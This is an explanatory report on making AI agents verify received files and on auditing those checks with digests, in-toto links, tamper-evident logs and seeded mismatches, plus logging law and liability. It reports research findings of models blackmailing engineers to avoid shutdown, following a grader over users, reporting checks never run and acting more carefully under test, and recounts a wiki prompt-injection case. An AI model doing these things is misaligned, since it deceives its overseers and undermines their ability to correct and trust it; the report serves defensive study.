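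The penalty for each check gives the agent a reason to skip some checks. With the third reward, checking scores better than accepting every file only if more than about 1.3% of files are mismatched. Above about 75%, rejecting files unopened scores better than checking them. These thresholds come from weighing the penalty for checking against the losses it prevents, as a company would when deciding where to put a checkpoint.

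The developer should vary the mismatch rate between tasks and give the agent clues to the rate, such as the sender's record. If half the files in every task were bad, the agent would learn to check everything, even files from a sender that has never made a mistake. At a realistic rate, such as one mismatch in 1,000 files, the agent would rarely see a bad file. Mixing high and low rates would provide enough examples of both matching and mismatched files. The penalty for accepting a bad file should also vary, because a mistake in a draft memo does less harm than one in a deployed program.

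Yang and colleagues' methods match parts of this design. Their DPO pairs all involved false results, so training on them resembles rewarding detection alone. Their GRPO training rewarded correct answers whether the search results were right or wrong, which is closer to the third reward, but it included no checks and so no penalty for making them.

### Whether the habit would transfer

An agent trained on price files with missing records might learn only to count records. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known similar case. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

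Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Earlier research had shown that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

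Broader training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell almost to zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to act and why, also helped.

These results suggest that training on seeded files alone would be too narrow, although misconduct and careless checking are different problems and may need different methods. A developer could also train the agent to advise a warehouse manager on which deliveries to inspect, or train it on documents explaining why a file with a matching digest can still contain an outdated price. Testing whether the habit transfers would need to include tools and kinds of mismatch that were absent from training.

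Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such explanations matter. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification, a written account of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. If this extends to checking, an agent that has read why receivers compare files with manifests might learn more from the same seeded tasks.

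Another possibility is that the agent learns to seek approval from whoever scores it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which reports Højmark and colleagues' experiment, explains why this is hard to detect. When the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

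To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained each version further on synthetic documents to make it believe that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then measured whose preference the model followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

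An agent trained on seeded mismatches could develop the same tendency. It might check carefully when a file looks like a training exercise, accept everything else, and still score very well in training. To test for this, a developer could adapt the same method by making one copy of the agent believe that its grader rewards speed while the user wants verified files, and another copy believe the reverse. If the first copy skips checks that the second runs, the agent is following the grader rather than the user.

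### What developers tell their models

AI developers also write down how models should treat tool results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks sources of instructions, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers and users. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has told it to follow them. The same applies to another agent's report if it arrives as a tool result.

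The ranking has an exception when the user evidently wants the agent to follow a tool's output. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 version clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes list no change to this rule in later updates, the most recent from August 2026.

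These rules concern who may give the agent orders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes the ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply. A false price or an out-of-date name for the chancellor is not an instruction, so an agent can follow the ranking perfectly and still repeat the error.

Other parts of the Model Spec come closer to requiring checks. Before calling a tool, the model should consider whether the tool and the party at the other end are trustworthy. If it delegates work, it must make sure any sub-agents keep to the limits the user agreed to. Those limits restrict what sub-agents may do but don't make their reports accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the spec.

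In one Model Spec example, a user asks the model to carry out the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and ask the user to confirm before changing anything. This works because the instructions are obviously strange. If the attacker had changed only one letter in the name of a package to install, the model would have had much less reason to ask.

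## Recording and auditing the checks

Once a company's agents check what they receive, someone will eventually ask for proof. The TODO Group describes a typical case in which a maintainer accepts an agent's code change, and months later a customer or auditor asks which checks came first, who approved the change and whether outsiders can inspect the evidence. The auditor has three questions to answer about any check:

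1. Did the check run?
2. Did it run on the same file that the pipeline later used?
3. Does it catch mismatches?

A good log can show whether a check ran, and digests recorded at every handoff can show whether it ran on the right files. Finding out whether the check catches errors requires a test with planted mismatches. A check may run every night on the right files and still catch nothing, because its rules don't cover the errors that actually occur.

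### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Agents sometimes report checks they never ran, so "digest verified" in an agent's report doesn't prove that anything ran. Signing the report only proves who wrote it. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "fake-check", in which someone with a valid key signs a record of a step that produces no files, such as a test run, without carrying it out. If the coding agent skips the build, the deploying agent will notice because it has no program to release, but the rest of the pipeline carries on as usual if the tests are skipped.

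The harness should therefore write the record and keep the signing key where the agent can't use it. For each check, it should record the artifact's digest, the declared and observed values, the command and its output, the time, and what the pipeline did next. It could also require signed results from two separate machines, so that an attacker would have to compromise both, but this wouldn't catch a bug in the checking program if both machines ran the same one.

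The best evidence is a check that the auditor can repeat. Kadaboina distinguishes a verdict, such as a reviewing model's opinion that an answer looks right, from a record that contains the claim, its source and the procedure for comparing them. An auditor can recount the price records a year later, but can compare them with the suppliers' websites only if the collecting agent saved the pages it used.

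### Recording custody with layouts and links

Securing each step separately leaves files unprotected between steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues cite an attack on Linux Mint's website that sent visitors an altered disk image, although every package inside it was signed. To cover these handoffs, in-toto uses two kinds of signed file. A layout lists the steps, the keys allowed to sign for each one and the files that should pass between them. A link records one completed step, with digests of what it took in (materials) and what it produced (products).

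A simplified layout for the price-report pipeline might look like this, leaving out the source code and packages that the build also uses:

```
collect   key:        collecting agent's harness
          products:   CREATE prices.json
                      DISALLOW *

clean     key:        cleaning agent's harness
          materials:  MATCH prices.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM collect
                      DISALLOW *
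          products:   CREATE cleaned.json
                      DISALLOW *

build     key:        coding agent's harness
          materials:  MATCH cleaned.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM clean
                      DISALLOW *
          products:   CREATE report.tar.gz
                      DISALLOW *

inspect   run:        tar -tzf report.tar.gz
          materials:  MATCH report.tar.gz WITH PRODUCTS FROM build
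                      DISALLOW report.tar.gz
```

Before releasing the program, the deploying agent's harness confirms that the company signed the layout and that the layout hasn't expired. It then looks for a link from each step, signed with the right key, and compares the digests in the links as the rules require. Finally, it runs the inspection to test the file that arrived, because the earlier comparisons are only between links.

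Suppose someone replaces cleaned.json in shared storage after the cleaning agent saves it. The coding agent builds the program from the replacement, and its harness signs an accurate link:

| Link | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | None | prices.json: a41c... |
| Clean | prices.json: a41c... | cleaned.json: 5be0... |
| Build | **cleaned.json: d97f...** | report.tar.gz: 38aa... |

All the signatures are valid and the digests of prices.json match, but verification fails at the materials of the build step because the digests d97f... and 5be0... differ. The company now knows that the file changed after the cleaning step and before the build. in-toto has a public demonstration of the same attack, in which someone adds a line to a program before an honest colleague packages it.

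The DISALLOW * rule stops the release by rejecting any file that no earlier rule has accepted. Under version 1.0 of the in-toto specification (2023), a MATCH rule that finds different digests only leaves the file unaccepted, and every list of rules ends with an implicit ALLOW *. The substituted file would therefore pass if the company forgot the DISALLOW line. In the 2019 paper's pseudocode, a failed match ends verification immediately, so a developer who worked from the paper could easily leave that line out.

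A valid set of links also doesn't prove that a step used only the files listed. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the recording tool includes only the files that someone explicitly names, whether or not the step opened them. The coding agent could list the right cleaned.json and build from another copy. To prevent this, the harness should give each step read-only copies of the listed files and no access to any others.

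Standard in-toto verification doesn't check a command's output or return value, so a link from a failed test run can pass. To reject failed tests, the company has to add an inspection that requires a return value of zero. The layout can also name the command that each step should run, but a different command produces only a warning, because people have harmless reasons to vary the command and an attacker can forge it.

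If the company used the same layout every week, someone could deliver last week's program with last week's links, and everything would match. To guard against this, the company can put the week in the filenames and let each layout expire after a few days.

Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past attacks on software supply chains and estimate that in-toto, as deployed in three real settings, could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. That estimate comes from analysis of the attacks and doesn't cover honest mistakes by authorized parties. For example, if the cleaning agent deletes 600 good records by mistake before its harness computes the digest, the links will still match.

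### Logs that reveal later changes

A company under investigation still holds its own keys, so it could write and sign a new set of links after something goes wrong. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. In its simplest form, a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 40 changes its digest, which then no longer matches entry 41. The last digest, called the head, depends on every entry in the log.

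In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much such a log reveals by generating a log of 10,000 agent actions and tampering with it at ten positions, including the last two. The fork in the last row is a second version of the log that starts the same way and then differs, so that the operator can show different histories to different people.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With digests also published elsewhere |
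|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. It also missed every fork because each version was consistent with itself. Someone with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain, and the result will be consistent too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log for agents' tool calls, notes that this rewrite could be detected only by checking the log against a head stored elsewhere.

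A Merkle tree makes individual entries much faster to verify. With four entries, the program computes a digest of each, combines them in two pairs, and combines the two results into a single head. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies the first entry's digest and the combined digest of the third and fourth. The auditor computes the rest and compares the result with the head. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

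The operator can also use the tree to prove that today's log contains everything in last month's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. The auditor needs last month's head to check this, so transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* advises users to keep their own copies of old heads. Auditors should also compare heads with one another, because the operator could give each of them a different one. Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If nobody checks the log, the operator can change it without being detected.

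The head must be stored where the operator can't alter it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish digests on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service or shared public log suitable when both parties have agreed on one. For the price-report company, emailing the head to its auditor every evening would be a reasonable start, although someone could still alter that day's entries before the email is sent.

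The log should be easy to search as well as hard to alter. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the rule that had evaluated a harmful action returned 79 results, only one of which was relevant. A search of structured fields returned only the relevant result. They wrote both the incident and the queries, and the text search was basic, but separate fields for the digest, the policy and the verdict would help an investigator with thousands of entries to search.

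Companies can't always keep everything they log, especially personal data. *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their digests, so the chain remains verifiable. Once the contents are gone, an auditor can confirm that a check took place but can't repeat it.

None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness, and that it can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are trustworthy. A log also can't correct an entry that was false from the start, such as "digest matched" recorded by a faulty harness that didn't compare anything.

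An auditor can find some missing entries by comparing the log with another system's records. If the computers' records show 400 package installations in November and the log contains 390 package checks, at least ten installations have no logged check. This works best if a different team, or at least a different program, keeps the second set of records.

### Measuring detection with seeded mismatches

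An auditor can test a check by planting mismatches and counting how many it catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the auditor plants 60 mismatches and the checkpoint catches 57. The detection rate is 95%, but another 60 could easily have given a different result. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

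(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 57 of 60, it gives about 86% to 98%. The number of seeds makes a large difference:

| Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 86% to 98% |
| 285 of 300 | 95% | 92% to 97% |

Sixty seeds are enough to distinguish a good check from a poor one, but not to show that a new version has improved from 95% to 97%. A digest comparison needs only a handful, because the program treats every changed file the same way. Larger numbers matter for checks that depend on a model's judgment.

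The interval also assumes that the seeds resemble the mismatches that will occur in practice. Sixty files with a missing last page would test only one kind of error. A better set might have ten each of altered files, wrong signers, missing records, swapped currencies, outdated prices and test results from an earlier version. The auditor should report each kind separately. If all three misses were outdated prices, the detection rate for that kind would be 7 of 10, with an interval of about 40% to 89%. Bagmar and Saraf's agents caught nearly every obvious misspelling and none of the vulnerable versions, so an average across the two would have been far from both rates.

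Clean files are just as important, since a checkpoint that rejects everything would catch all 60 seeded files. Each seeded file should have a clean copy that is identical except for the mismatch. If the checkpoint flags both, it is probably reacting to something other than the mismatch, such as an unusual filename.

Sixty clean files are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, though. If the checkpoint flags two of them, the interval runs from about 1% to 11%. With the values used earlier, a check is worth running only if its false-alarm rate is below about 8%, so the auditor still wouldn't know whether to run this one. Three flags among 300 clean files would give an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%, which is entirely below that threshold.

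The clean files should come from the company's own pipeline, and someone should confirm that they are clean. Kadaboina had the same group of models review code from two test sets, and the false-alarm rates on the two sets differed by about 40 percentage points. One likely reason is that some of the supposedly correct solutions contained faults.

Seeds must not reach live use. They are safest in a copy of the pipeline that can't deploy programs, send email or make payments. A seed that imitates a malicious package should contain a harmless script that only records that it ran. If the auditor wants to test the live pipeline, a separate program should keep a list of the seeds' digests and replace any seed that passes the checkpoint with its clean twin before the next step. That program should also intercept messages to suppliers so that they don't search for records that aren't missing.

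The agent should have no access to the list and no other way to recognize a seed. Seeds should arrive by the normal route, at normal times and among many ordinary files. The auditor should score each seed by what the pipeline did with it, and use new seeds for every audit in case an agent has stored notes about the old ones.

A capable agent may still recognize a test and behave more carefully than usual. Auditors can test for this by showing another model a mix of ordinary files and clean twins and asking which ones come from the audit. If that model does better than chance, the agent may also be able to tell them apart.

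The logs can also show whether the agent checks seeded files more often than ordinary ones. Suppose it opened the manifest for 58 of the 60 seeded files but for only 400 of 1,000 ordinary files of the same kinds. The mismatches weren't visible until it opened the manifest, so something else must have made it more careful. If it catches almost every mismatch when it opens the manifest, but opens it for only 40% of ordinary files, its real detection rate is closer to 40% than to 95%. Fixed code avoids most of this problem because it runs the same comparison whether or not anyone is testing it.

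### Logging laws and audit standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers (who develop the systems) and deployers (who use them) to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and the logging articles are in those sections. Some guidance is out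 of date, including Microsoft's page on data provenance for agents, which still gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

The weekly price report almost certainly isn't high-risk, so the company could run it without any of these logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. It also doesn't specifically require a record of whether an agent compared a file with its manifest.

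In the US, the duties depend on the industry. Kadaboina lists several, including health privacy rules on examining activity in systems that hold patient data and a Colorado insurance regulation that calls for an audit log of individual decisions. Kadaboina reads these and similar rules as requiring records that an outside auditor can replay. That reading seems too strong for a rule that only requires a company to record and examine activity, and Kadaboina acknowledges that nobody has settled whether replayable records would satisfy any of the rules.

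A closer equivalent in financial auditing is AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence for listed companies. It requires auditors who rely on electronic information that a company received from outside to evaluate how the company obtained it and whether the company may have changed it. A log of digests at each handoff would help answer both questions.

Standards specifically for agents are at an early stage. In early 2026, NIST requested public comments on agent security and, in a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, asked how agents can log their actions in a way that others can verify. Neither document imposes any duties. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an Internet-Draft that proposes a hash-chained log format for agents, with optional signatures but no requirement to publish digests elsewhere.

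### Who answers for a missed mismatch

The law is clearest for physical goods. Under the UN convention on international sales, a business buyer must examine a delivery as soon as is practicable. A buyer who doesn't report a defect within a reasonable time after they should have found it generally loses the right to complain. A buyer who signs for 40 cartons without counting them may therefore have to bear the loss if two are missing.

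The law is less clear for a file of price records, which may count as a service or licensed data instead of goods. If an outside contractor collects the prices, the contract should state what the contractor must declare, how long the company has to check it, whose log counts in a dispute and who pays for errors found later. Most open-source licenses provide the software "as is" and exclude liability, so if the pricetable package turns out to be malicious, the company probably can't recover its losses from the maintainers.

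A new EU product liability directive gives consumers stronger rights. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for injury or damage to private property even if it wasn't careless and the defect came from an open-source component. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover a business that loses money because of a wrong price report.

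The AI Act gives some responsibility to the receiver. A deployer that controls the input data of a high-risk system must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer that breaks this rule can be fined, but the Act doesn't establish who must compensate whom.

The largest open question is whether a company is negligent if its agents don't check what they receive. Such checks may be rare today, but following common practice isn't always a defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug operators didn't supply them either. Radios were cheap and available, and digest comparisons are now available and take little computation. A court might apply the same reasoning to a company that installed an altered package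 without comparing its digest, but the reasoning would be harder to extend to checks that are expensive to run or often wrong.
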